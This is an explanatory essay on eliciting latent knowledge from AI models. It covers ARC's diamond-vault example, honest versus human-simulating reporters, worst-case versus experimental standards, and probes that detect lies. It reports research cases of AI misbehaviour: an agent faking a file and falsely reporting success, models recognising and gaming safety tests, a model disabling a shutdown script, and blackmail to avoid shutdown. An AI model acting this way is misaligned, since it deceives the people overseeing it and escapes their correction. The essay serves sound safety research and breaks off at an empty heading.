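# Worst-case guarantees versus empirical methods for eliciting latent knowledge

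## What does it mean to elicit what a model knows?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, named the problem and introduced its standard example. "Latent" means hidden from the person who asks. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model need not observe the fact directly either. For example, a drone and its operator may receive the same laser readings of a room, but only the drone's software can turn them into good guesses about shapes and distances.

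Gaps between what a model registers and what it tells people already appear in routine work. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) everyday errands in simulated applications. One errand was to return a cabinet and forward the email with the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created a text file with the original file's name, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label, and itScored higher than the first agent for completing the task.

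Anyone who reads the log of that agent's actions can catch the lie. ELK mainly concerns cases where the log would not help, because people cannot follow what it records or because the relevant fact never leaves the model's internal computation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a mild example of unspoken knowledge. It describes a tool that turns a model's internal numbers into readable text. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, the tool showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though Claude never said so. The figure was 26% on a common coding benchmark and less than 1% in real conversations. These percentages are rough because the tool's output sometimes includes made-up details.

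### The diamond in the vault

ARC's example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, and so leaves them to an AI system. The core of the system is the *predictor*, a model that uses the footage so far to forecast what the camera will show if the vault carries out a given sequence of actions. People judge how good the forecast footage looks, and another model learns to predict their judgements. A planner then searches many action sequences for one whose forecast footage looks good.

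People can follow some of the simpler action sequences, but the rest are too complicated, so they have to judge those by the footage alone. Footage of a diamond on its pedestal looks the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and the camera now shows a false picture. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), a retelling for lay readers, gives the simple example of a photograph of the diamond taped over the lens. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the planner searches for actions that produce good footage, and faking the footage may be the easiest way to get it.

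The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it, because it may fail once the vault's plans become sophisticated enough, and it leaves the owner adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself. They would rather use what the predictor has already computed. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the screen will still show a diamond after the theft, its computation must somewhere represent the fact that the camera no longer shows the room. An owner who could ask about that and get a truthful answer could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

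### Two reporters

The added component that answers such questions is the *reporter*. ARC pictures it as a second output head on the predictor. The network first infers what is happening, then one head turns the result into footage and the other turns it into answers. The obvious way to train the reporter is to reward correct answers about scenes simple enough for people to be sure about, and hope that the answers stay correct when the scenes become too hard for people to judge.

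Two very different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. One is the *direct translator*, which answers using the predictor's own model of the world. Suppose the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks only about whether the diamond is in the vault, in a robber's pack, or out of the country. The direct translator finds the diamond among those points and picks the human description that fits. The other is the *human simulator*, which works out what a human evaluator would believe after seeing the forecast footage and the actions, and gives that belief as its answer.

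| What happens | What the camera shows | What the evaluator believes | Direct translator: "Is the diamond in the room?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond in the room?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Diamond on its pedestal | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera faked | Diamond on its pedestal | It is there | No | Yes |

Both reporters give the same answer when the diamond is safe, a case the evaluator can label correctly. Adding clumsy thefts to the training data does not separate them, because an evaluator who sees the thief's hand cover the lens will know that something is wrong, and both reporters will say so. They give different answers only when the camera is faked, and the evaluator cannot label that case correctly. They therefore have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces) on the training data, and it is not obvious which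 of them training would produce.

Mistakes by the evaluator make things worse. If someone labels the faked scene "yes", training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly and favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake. A human simulator leaves the owner no better off, because when a plan fools people watching through the camera, the simulator gives the same wrong answers they would.

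This picture assumes that a translation exists and that training could find it. The translation may be very complicated when the predictor's concepts do not match human ones, a difficulty known as *ontology mismatch*.

### The problem stated precisely

ARC measures any proposed solution against what it calls the unaligned benchmark, the model a developer would train without trying to elicit its knowledge. The benchmark consists of an architecture *M*, a loss function *L* and an optimisation algorithm that searches for parameters with a low loss. A solution has to supply a modified architecture *M*⁺, which has the same inputs and outputs as *M* but can afterwards answer a question *Q* in ordinary language, and a procedure for training it. It succeeds if it meets these conditions:

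- Training *M*⁺ takes a similar amount of computation to training *M*, and the finished model runs in similar time.
- When nobody asks a question, *M*⁺ does its original task about as well as *M*, with a similar loss.
- When somebody asks *Q*, *M*⁺ gives an answer *A* that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer *A*′.

The limit on computation matters because ARC expects strong incentives to build systems like the SmartVault if they prove effective. If honest answers required many times more computation, a developer might do without them. The limit also rules out an otherwise natural solution, which is to have people and AI assistants study the world until they understand everything the predictor understands. ARC considers it plausible that this would take much more computation than training the predictor.

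ARC wants straight answers only to questions that people already understand, and does not ask the model to teach them new concepts or settle borderline cases. Suppose a model describes the world in terms of constantly shifping physical fields, and someone asks whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago. If the chair has just stood there, the model should say yes, even if "the same chair" is an odd notion in its own terms. If someone has swapped it for an identical chair, it is plainly wrong to answer that nothing has happened to it. Christiano and colleagues think this narrow kind of elicitation has a good chance of being enough for safety. They argue that by the time it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

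### When does a model know better?

The problem depends on what "know" means, and ARC has no formal definition of it. Instead, ARC uses informal criteria to decide whether a proposed failure counts as one. The model must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, and it must know that the answer is wrong. ARC finds it easiest to believe that the model meets the last criterion when it correctly predicts the consequences of an event but denies that the event took place.

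The vault example illustrates a longer, more explicit version of the criteria. Suppose the vault's own plan replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the predictor foresees this, and the reporter still answers that the diamond is in the room. The question is about a physical object, and its meaning is clear both here and in the training examples. "Yes" and "no" are very different answers. The diamond's whereabouts have visible effects that people roughly understand. The model can predict how people talk about diamonds and rooms, even in hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly wherever people could find out the truth.

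The remaining criteria concern what goes on inside the model. The diamond's location has to be relevant to the predictor's original task of forecasting footage. Some feature of the computation has to track that location reliably and improve the predictor's forecasts by doing so. That feature also has to contribute to the forecast in this particular case, so that the forecast is correct because the model registered the swap.

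ARC treats a scenario that meets all of these as compelling evidence against a proposal. It can imagine such a scenario in which the model still did not "really" know, and it leaves the final decision to human judgement. ARC defends this seemingly loose standard by arguing that the failures it has found so far are so blatant that the exact definition doesn't affect whether they count.

Experimenters need a criterion for belief that they can apply to thousands of transcripts. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which aims to detect statements that a model believes to be false, counts a model as believing something if at least one of three conditions holds: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool; the model says it with high probability once the experimenters remove a pressure to say the opposite; or the model did well in training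 that required learning it.

These tests are much easier to apply than ARC's, but they cover less. None of them requires finding the feature inside the model that tracks the truth. The test that removes a pressure would miss a human simulator, which reports the evaluator's belief whether or not anything pushes it to lie. The other two work when the experimenters already know the truth from the transcript or training data, but the stolen diamond case is hard because nobody knows the truth.

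### Reading the numbers inside

According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an introduction to the problem by the research group EleutherAI, the most common way to find out what a model has learned is some variation on asking it. Much of the experimental work instead looks at the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes between taking in its input and producing its output.

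A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) uses logistic regression as its probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Because the probe is simple, a high success rate suggests that the property was already present in the activations in a fairly direct form, rather than computed by the probe.

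The usual measure of success is *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so anyone using a detector still has to choose the score above which it flags a case, and accept the errors that result.

The same paper shows why a good probe falls short of ARC's idea of knowledge, which requires that the model use the feature the probe detects. Goel and colleagues gave five small model set-ups chains of arithmetic in which they had secretly corrupted an earlier step. Linear probes distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the corruption would lead to a wrong final answer. The activations therefore carried information about the corruption, but the strength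 of that signal barely predicted what the model would do.

Still, activations can hold evidence that the text lacks. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two *model organisms*, models trained to have a known flaw or secret. Both denied having a particular hidden goal, but one of them had it and was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not have told the lie from the honest denial. A probe more complex than a linear one separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a fixed threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

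### Two standards of success

Whether a result like that counts as progress on ELK depends on the standard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a worst-case guarantee that a method works whatever form the model's internal reasoning takes. In practice, it looks for a training strategy to which nobody can find a *counterexample*, a coherent scenario in which the strategy produces a model that knows the right answer but gives a wrong one. One researcher proposes a strategy and another tries to break it, and they start over if they find a single plausible failure, even an unlikely one. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the announcement of a contest that followed the 2021 report, ARC wrote that it could describe such a failure for every strategy it had thought of, and that situations of this kind "may or may not come up in practice".

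Under the other standard, a method succeeds if it scores well on existing models and beats the alternatives. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents with secret instructions to pursue a second task the user had not asked for. The best probe identified the steps serving that task with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest rival that read only the text of the agents' actions. Experimenters need the right answers to compute such a score, so they work with cases where they can get them from another source, such as a log of what the agent did or a secret that someone planted in the model.

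## Why demand a guarantee, and why settle for experiments?

The choice between seeking a worst-case guarantee and measuring success on existing models depends largely on whether failures in today's models help predict failures in later ones, and on how far researchers can trust their reasoning about systems that don't exist yet.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a *builder*, who proposes ways to train a reporter, and a *breaker*, who looks for ways they could fail. One person can play both parts. A round goes like this:

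1. The builder proposes a training strategy, such as rewarding correct answers about scenes that people understand.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which specifies how the predictor works inside and how the people who label the data reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that case, such as the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead, such as the human simulator.
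5. The builder tries to show that the breaker's scenario is implausible, either by finding a contradiction in it or by arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder succeeds at the last step, the breaker has to find another test case. Otherwise the builder has to find another strategy.

In ARC's usual test case, the predictor and the human labeller both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of variables joined by arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor takes the footage so far and the planned actions as given, and works out probabilities for all the other variables, including the footage to come. Christiano and colleagues argue that such a predictor is logically and physically possible, so a strategy meant to work for every predictor has to work for this one. They don't expect a real model to be this tidy, but they expect messier models to do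 some reasoning of this kind, and see no reason why the mess would make an honest reporter easier to train.

The breaker's stories still have to be coherent. In *My research methodology* (2021), an essay published some months before the ELK report, Paul Christiano describes an incoherent one about an AI that predicts the world by simulating it in terms of atoms. This is impossible because the computer running the simulation would be part of what it had to simulate. Christiano replaced it with a milder story that raised the same difficulty, in which the model uses concepts at a lower level than human ones. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked in a comment how compelling a failure story had to be. Christiano replied that he has a low bar and treats a story as plausible until something proves it implausible.

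Most rounds stay informal. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of strategies at once, and the builder fills in details only if that proves difficult. Either player should be able to be more precise when asked, just as a mathematician should be able to turn a sketch into a full proof, though the players can't be quite as precise as a mathematician. Christiano points out that a theorist can show an algorithm is slow by writing down the exact input that slows it, but nobody can completely specify a story about the world.

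ARC would count either of two outcomes of the game as success. One is a strategy that survives every attack the researchers can think of and is ready for practical tests. The other is a test case that defeats every strategy and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. Even the first outcome would fall short of a proof. Christiano expects at best some convincing arguments, backed by years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure. ARC therefore aims for a guarantee, but the word is rather strong for what the game alone can produce.

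### ARC's case for the worst case

ARC mainly fears that a method will work for models about as capable as people and stop working soon afterwards. Many methods rely on evaluators noticing when a model tries to fool them. Such a method may work for years while models are less capable than the evaluators, then fail quickly in each field where models overtake them. If progress is fast, researchers may not have time to invent a replacement.

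ARC also expects little warning, because researchers cannot directly observe how a model outwits experts until some model is able to, and by then the danger may be close. Even then the failure could be hard to spot, since a human simulator scores perfectly on every case evaluators can check.

These two premises are a reason to prepare for failures before they appear, but they don't show that pen and paper is the best way to do it. ARC's argument for working on paper is that ideas are quicker to test there. Christiano and colleagues say they can examine many strategies in the time it would take to implement one. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it generally behaves. They can also use very simple imaginary cases, since the strategy has to work there too, and an ambitious goal rules out most candidates early. For these reasons they think the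 worst-case problem could be easier than the practical one, if it has a solution.

Many machine-learning researchers have told ARC that theoretical work on AI safety lacks good feedback. Christiano and colleagues share much of this concern but think their game avoids the problem. They use only strategies and counterexamples that they believe they could make precise, so they seldom get stuck arguing about whether a counterexample "really" defeats a strategy. This is a reasonable defence against vagueness but a weaker one against shared blind spots, because the game can reveal only failures that a participant can imagine.

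ARC argues that the search would be worthwhile even if it never found a solution. Knowing where the best strategies break down helps experimenters decide what to measure, and they can try the discarded strategies if existing methods begin to fail.

In 2021, Christiano saw perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change the whole outlook. In its report, ARC was also optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would have made significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. ARC has still not published a worst-case solution, and its research has moved on to estimating models' behavior from their weights.

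### When does it make sense to assume the worst?

People have different reasons for assuming that things will go badly, and they often confuse them. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tries to separate them in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). He wrote it after noticing that he had mixed up two of the reasons himself.

Fixing some of the flaws in a safety check achieves little when an adversary is searching for those that remain. Suppose ten clever people check the plans of an AI that is trying to deceive them. Even if nearly all possible plans are harmless, the AI will look for a harmful one that the checkers will miss.

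Training, by contrast, isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model. The usual procedure, gradient descent, adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its loss. If there are dangerous models that could get through training, they can do harm only if training produces them, so the risk depends on how common they are among the models that training might find. If half of those models were safe, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

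This is a serious challenge to how ARC judges proposals. The breaker wins by showing that training could produce a human simulator, while a developer would like to know how likely that is. But once the reporter has been trained, the vault's planner searches many action sequences for one that the reporter approves, so it tends to pick out any plan that the reporter approves wrongly. A reporter that is wrong about one plan in a million could therefore be much less safe than it sounds. The chance of training a bad reporter still matters, but so do even the rarest errors of the trained reporter once a powerful planner is searching against it.

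A third reason to demand a guarantee applies even if the worst case is unlikely. Cryptographers design their methods for an eavesdropper who reads every message, though most people's messages have no such reader. A method that is secure against that eavesdropper is also secure in easier cases, and if no method is, cryptographers learn that they must keep eavesdroppers out some other way. ARC's reasoning is closest to this, since it wants a strategy that works for any predictor, likely or not. Christiano also compares ARC's work to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions. He concedes that most of theoretical computer science gets through this informal stage quickly.

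Another reason concerns where effort does the most good. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster, *p*, depends on how far progress in safety, *a*, exceeds the difficulty of the problem, *d*, according to the logistic curve *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*))). A small increase in *a* then raises *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that increase. This multiplier is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore work on situations worse than she expects, and someone who thinks it very likely should work on better ones. This argument favours working on cases where *p* is near 50%, which need not be the worst cases.

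Finally, there may be a hundred ways for things to go wrong, each of them unlikely, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels the training data. It can be worth some people's time to deal with them one by one. The reasons call for different replies when somebody objects that a scenario is far-fetched:

| Reason for assuming the worst | Shlegeris's reply to "that is far-fetched" |
|---|---|
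| An adversary is searching for gaps | It would be a strange thing to happen by chance, but something is selecting for it |
| Most of the possible outcomes are bad | It isn't far-fetched, so let us discuss how likely it really is |
| The solution should be general | Perhaps, but a solution to this case will probably work whatever the facts turn out to be |
| Effort does most good there | Perhaps, but this is where work makes the biggest difference |
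| Many small risks add up | It probably won't happen, but it is still worth preventing |

The third reply doesn't answer the objection that the pessimistic assumption makes the problem impossible. Many people have raised this objection with Christiano, arguing that any algorithm must fail under some conditions. He answers that researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out clearly why they can't. He calls his optimism a "soup" of intuitions and lists feasibility among his biggest concerns about the method.

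### Why not rank proposals by how much they reduce risk?

Suppose a new strategy reduced the chance of ending up with a human simulator from 50% to 5%. It would still lose the game as soon as the breaker described one scenario from the remaining 5%. It seems more natural to rank proposals by how much they lower the risk. A ranking would also help a developer decide what to use if powerful systems arrived before the game was over.

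Christiano replies that the value of most proposals depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as what kinds of things neural networks learn, how they generalise and how this changes as they grow. He would like a method that works whatever those facts turn out to be. ARC adds that people who expect things to go well without such a method seem to rely on one of two hopes. One is that ELK will prove easy in practice, even for very capable models. The other is that people can make do with weaker models they understand until those models help to solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues think a worst-case solution would remove the need for either hope, and that even an unsuccessful search for one makes both hopes more likely to come true.

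ARC has good reason to distrust exact rankings, but uncertainty about the facts doesn't make all proposals equally good, and a developer about to release a model has to choose between imperfect methods. ARC doesn't really deny this, since its 2021 report says that even some of the simplest approaches would probably play a role in a practical attempt, and that a "best guess" method would use many of the ideas that fail on its own counterexamples. Experiments can also help establish the facts that a ranking needs.

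### What experiments offer

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) is the most detailed recent argument for experiments. In it, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how a network's internal computation produces its behaviour, explains why it gave up the more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole networks as its main goal. The team now starts from a longer-term aim, such as detecting deception in future models, and chooses a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that should track progress towards that aim. A proxy task is good if success at it would persuade the team that it was closer to the aim.

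They changed course partly because they had found it so easy to fool themselves. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations down into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a recognisable meaning. For the first half of the year they tried to make the features reproduce the original activations more accurately. The accuracy improved, but the team learned little about whether the tool was useful. They learned more from proxy tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on these features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, and this turned out to be largely false. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that the tool was good at suggesting things nobody had thought to look for, but worse than simpler methods, such as linear probes, at detecting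 or changing a known concept. He said in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

Experiments can also be useful straight away, before anyone has a full account of how a model works. When Anthropic ran its existing safety tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. It had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and computed the difference between the activations they produced. Subtracting this difference while the model ran made it less aware of being tested, and misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%, which showed that the original score was misleading. Google DeepMind notes that the subtraction might itself have introduced some bad behaviour, but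 doubts that it did.

ARC accepts that the cases it fears may never arise. Experiments sometimes reveal a mundane explanation for alarming behaviour. While working through a series of maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it complied every time. A similar instruction did not always work on some of OpenAI's coding models, so confusion may not explain every case.

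Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues more broadly from measured progress in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Anthropic uses one AI agent to put a model into situations that might provoke bad behaviour, and another model to judge what it does. Its models improved markedly on this measure over six months of 2025. A modest amount of targeted training reduced one kind of misbehaviour, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, to essentially zero in Sonnet 4.5, and it remained there as of January 2026. The Sonnet 4.5 tests are a reason to be careful with any score of zero, because a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour. Leike thinks this awareness had some effect, but a small one compared with the overall improvement. A later model, Opus 4.5, was both less aware of tests and better behaved after Anthropic removed training data that had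 encouraged this awareness.

Experimenters struggle most to get correct answers that don't depend on human judgement. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to produce them in bulk. Transluce would train an "oversight model" on a huge number of experiments on another model, each written as a short computer program. For example, one program checks whether a model deliberately underperforms when tested. It generates 20 tasks of a given type, runs the model on each with and without a "safety eval" label, has a judge model rate the replies from 0 to 10, and reports whether the unlabelled replies score more than 1.5 points higher on average. The oversight model learns to predict the results of such programs, and to work backwards from a result to the kinds of task that would produce it. Steinhardt argues that this training data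 can never be wrong, because the correct answer is whatever the program outputs when it is run.

This would avoid the human labelling mistakes that push a reporter towards simulating the labellers. But the program shows only what score the judge model gave, and a poor judge will measure effort poorly. The plan also best suits questions about how a model behaves. To find out whether the diamond is still in the vault, somebody would have to write a program whose output depends on the diamond itself, and writing that program is as hard as the original problem. Transluce intends to scale up in stages, checking at each stage whether the plan is working.

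Google DeepMind acknowledges that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such admissions but fail on real strategic deception. Researchers can make some tests more realistic by imitating the position of people overseeing a model smarter than they are. For example, they can avoid reading the model's output and show it only to a weaker model. When even the best proxy is very limited, the team would usually wait until models are advanced enough to study properly. ARC fears that waiting will leave too little time, because there may be only a short interval between when such experiments become easy and when the answers are urgent.

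### How to divide the effort

The two sides disagree less than their standards suggest. In 2021 Christiano already wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experimental work mattered. Experiments might also reveal unforeseen problems or helpful facts. Even if theorists found a very good algorithm, he expected that making it work in practice would take orders of magnitude more work than the theory.

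Google DeepMind likewise treats complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and thinks some researchers should keep pursuing open-ended science, although the team disagrees internally about how many. It argues that the next researcher to choose a project would probably do more good on a task with measurable results. In a companion post, the team says that interpretability can have a significant impact even if our understanding of models is far from complete. The case for its approach depends partly on the first truly dangerous systems resembling current language models. The team expects this if such systems arrive soon, and accepts that anyone who expects very different systems has less reason to be excited by the approach.

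Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce, and that nobody has solved the harder version. He thinks people don't have to solve it directly if they can build a model that is as good as they are at safety research and that they can trust to do it. He says they will be able to check its work because it is in their own field. Seth Herd of the Astera Institute, a sceptic quoted in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), thinks that good behaviour by today's assistants is very little evidence about more capable and independent systems.

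Evan Hubinger supports handing research over to models, but argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people must also work on the hard cases themselves. An automated researcher has to be trustworthy before anyone can rely on it, and there may be too little time to leave everything to the end. He wants researchers to build model organisms with the flaws they fear, so they can experiment on a problem before it appears on its own. He also puts much of his hope in reading models' internals. He argues that a more capable model can behave better during a test, but that it isn't clear it can get better at not thinking about the test. ARC's concern about ontology mismatch applies here, because a model's thoughts could be present in its activations in a form that no human would recognise.

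## Which training strategies have counterexamples defeated?

After the obvious strategy of training on easy questions, Christiano and colleagues tested eight more in the builder-breaker game. Three change the training data so that a human simulator would get some answers wrong. The other five add a penalty meant to fall more heavily on the human simulator than on the direct translator. ARC found a counterexample to each strategy, though it thought some of the counterexamples were much weaker than others.

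### Better training data

The builder has a trusted person run the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching the footage, and label the results herself. This is meant to stop a human simulator from getting a perfect score by copying the observers. Suppose people could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera if they looked. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives wrong answers in training, while the direct translator answers correctly.

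These labels rule out a reporter that imitates a hasty observer, but not one that imitates an extremely thorough observer. The operator's plan consists of ideas that people understand, so a reporter that checks all hundred vulnerabilities gets every label right. The reporter doesn't need perfect inference from everything people know, which would take far too much computation. It only has to detect a trick when the predictor does, because otherwise the direct translator would miss the trick too. If the vault's planner finds an attack that depends on something no human knows, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt memory under innocent-looking conditions, the direct translator reports the tampering but the thorough human simulator does not.

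The natural reply is to teach the operator the missing facts. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results until the operator understood enough to carry out such attacks and label them. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and do this as well as possible. This assumption is generous, because methods for training such assistants, including debate, have their own problems.

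The breaker answers that gradient descent and human learning may need very different amounts of computation to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent makes whatever adjustments improve the predictor's forecasts, while people learn through arguments and experiments that they can follow. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might take much less computation to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK is allowed only a little more computation than the original model, which may not be enough for people to learn what the predictor knows. Training could then produce a reporter that simulates the best-informed human possible within that limit.

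This counterexample depends on a guess about relative efficiency. ARC says in a footnote that it seems at least superficially plausible, and that a builder could undermine it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

If gradient descent learns so efficiently, people could try using it to improve their own picture of the world. *Imitative generalisation* searches for the changes to that picture that most help people predict the footage, penalising changes they find improbable. The operator adopts the result and uses it to label the data. In the best case, her new picture is as good as the one gradient descent could have found with the same resources. But she can label the data only if the new picture still contains things like diamonds and robbers, and the best picture for predicting footage may not. In that case, she could predict exactly what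 the camera will show and still be unable to say whether the diamond is in the room.

### Ontology mismatch

An *ontology* here is the set of concepts a person or model uses to represent the world. The counterexample to imitative generalisation is an ontology mismatch, and Christiano and colleagues treat such mismatches as the key obstacle in the rest of their report. They were very unsure how much of the remaining difficulty of ELK these mismatches account for, and thought it might be anything from 5% to 50%.

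ARC describes several ways a model's concepts might differ from human ones. A model might represent the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, a case ARC finds useful for examples but considers unlikely. Or it might predict society from principles that never refer to what any individual believes or wants. ARC worries most about messy cases, where the model's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones and may not have short explanations. In 2021 it noted that researchers could recognise some of the computations inside large language models, but that there were many they could not.

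Translation can still be possible despite a mismatch. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to aliens giving us the code of the simulation we live in and enough computing power to run it. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover such code by themselves, but could perhaps match it to everyday objects within a few years by watching it run. To use this for training, ARC would need to describe how people could recognise the correct match for any model. This is the original problem again, because a careless search could find a human simulator.

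An earlier attempt to define the correct match shows how this happens. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that values states of the world as described by an old model and then adopts a new one. If *φ* translates new states into old ones, and *U* gives the value of each old state, the agent can value a new state *s* at *U*(*φ*(*s*)). The paper looks for translations in both directions that let each model simulate the other and make similar predictions about what the agent will sense. But suppose the world is in state *X* and someone has tampered with the sensors so that people think it is in state *Y*. Christiano and colleagues point out that translating *X* as *Y*, which is the human simulator's mistake, fits this test best because the human model then predicts the observations correctly.

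More recent theory gives some reason to think that correct translations often exist. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions using different internal variables. It proves that under certain conditions one agent can be sure that its variables are a function of the other's. The result holds approximately when the conditions do. If "the diamond is in the room" met those conditions, a direct translator would exist. But ARC already assumes that one exists, and the breaker needs only to show that training might find something else.

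### More sensors and more experiments

Several people suggested giving the evaluators more information, and Paul Christiano replied in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. One suggestion was to install extra sensors, leave them out of the predictor's training, and show their readings only to the people who label the data. A human simulator could learn to predict those readings too, since a capable model may be able to work out where the sensors are.

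Another suggestion was to train a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, and then ask it about many sensors that nobody has installed. But all the training examples come from real sensors. A model that can detect that a sensor doesn't exist may treat the description as a sign that something odd has happened to the data, instead of predicting what the sensor would have shown.

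An AI could also suggest experiments to expose tampering, but an experiment can itself tamper with the room and produce alarming evidence about a safe diamond. The owner might therefore worry only when a short series of actions exposes a problem. This rule fails in Christiano's example, where tampering that takes 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to undo. An attack of 200 steps then takes only 10 steps to expose. An attack of 2,100 steps takes 200, which is longer than it would take to tamper with an untouched room, so the most thoroughly corrupted rooms would look the safest.

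Finally, hidden tampering might begin with the same steps as visible tampering, which would make it detectable. Christiano imagines an AI that first installs a device that will cut off its power unless its next 50,000 actions match a preset code. Changing any of these actions stops the tampering altogether, so there is no visible version to compare it with. He claims only that such failures are possible and doesn't estimate their likelihood.

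In the contest announcement, the Alignment Research Center said it suspected that better data would not be enough to solve ELK, and that training would probably have to consider a reporter's internal structure as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues have since studied formally when correct feedback makes a model honest.

### Penalties on the reporter

A *regulariser* is a penalty that training adds to the ordinary measure of error. The reporter's training then minimises

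loss on the answers + *λ* × penalty,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training should prefer the one with the lower penalty. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator.

#### Complexity

The simplest candidate is complexity, the amount of information needed to describe the reporter. A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people see the world, while a direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. But those definitions may get longer as the predictor grows, while the human simulator stays the same size.

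As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a human simulator takes 10⁹ bits to describe, regardless of the predictor, and that a direct translator takes 10 bits for each node (variable) in the predictor's model.

| Nodes in the predictor | Human simulator | Direct translator | Reporter with the lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 10⁹ bits | 10⁸ bits | Direct translator |
| 10⁸ | 10⁹ bits | 10⁹ bits | Neither |
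| 10⁹ | 10⁹ bits | 10¹⁰ bits | Human simulator |

Increasing *λ* doesn't help, because it multiplies both penalties equally. Training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is, makes the translator shorter but doesn't limit its length.

Christiano and colleagues give a more exact example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the total number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of objects with typical sizes and movements. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. A human simulator stores only how the objects behave, which takes less extra information as the objects get bigger. If the objects are large enough, the direct translator,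 which is the honest reporter, is more complex than the human simulator.

#### Computation time

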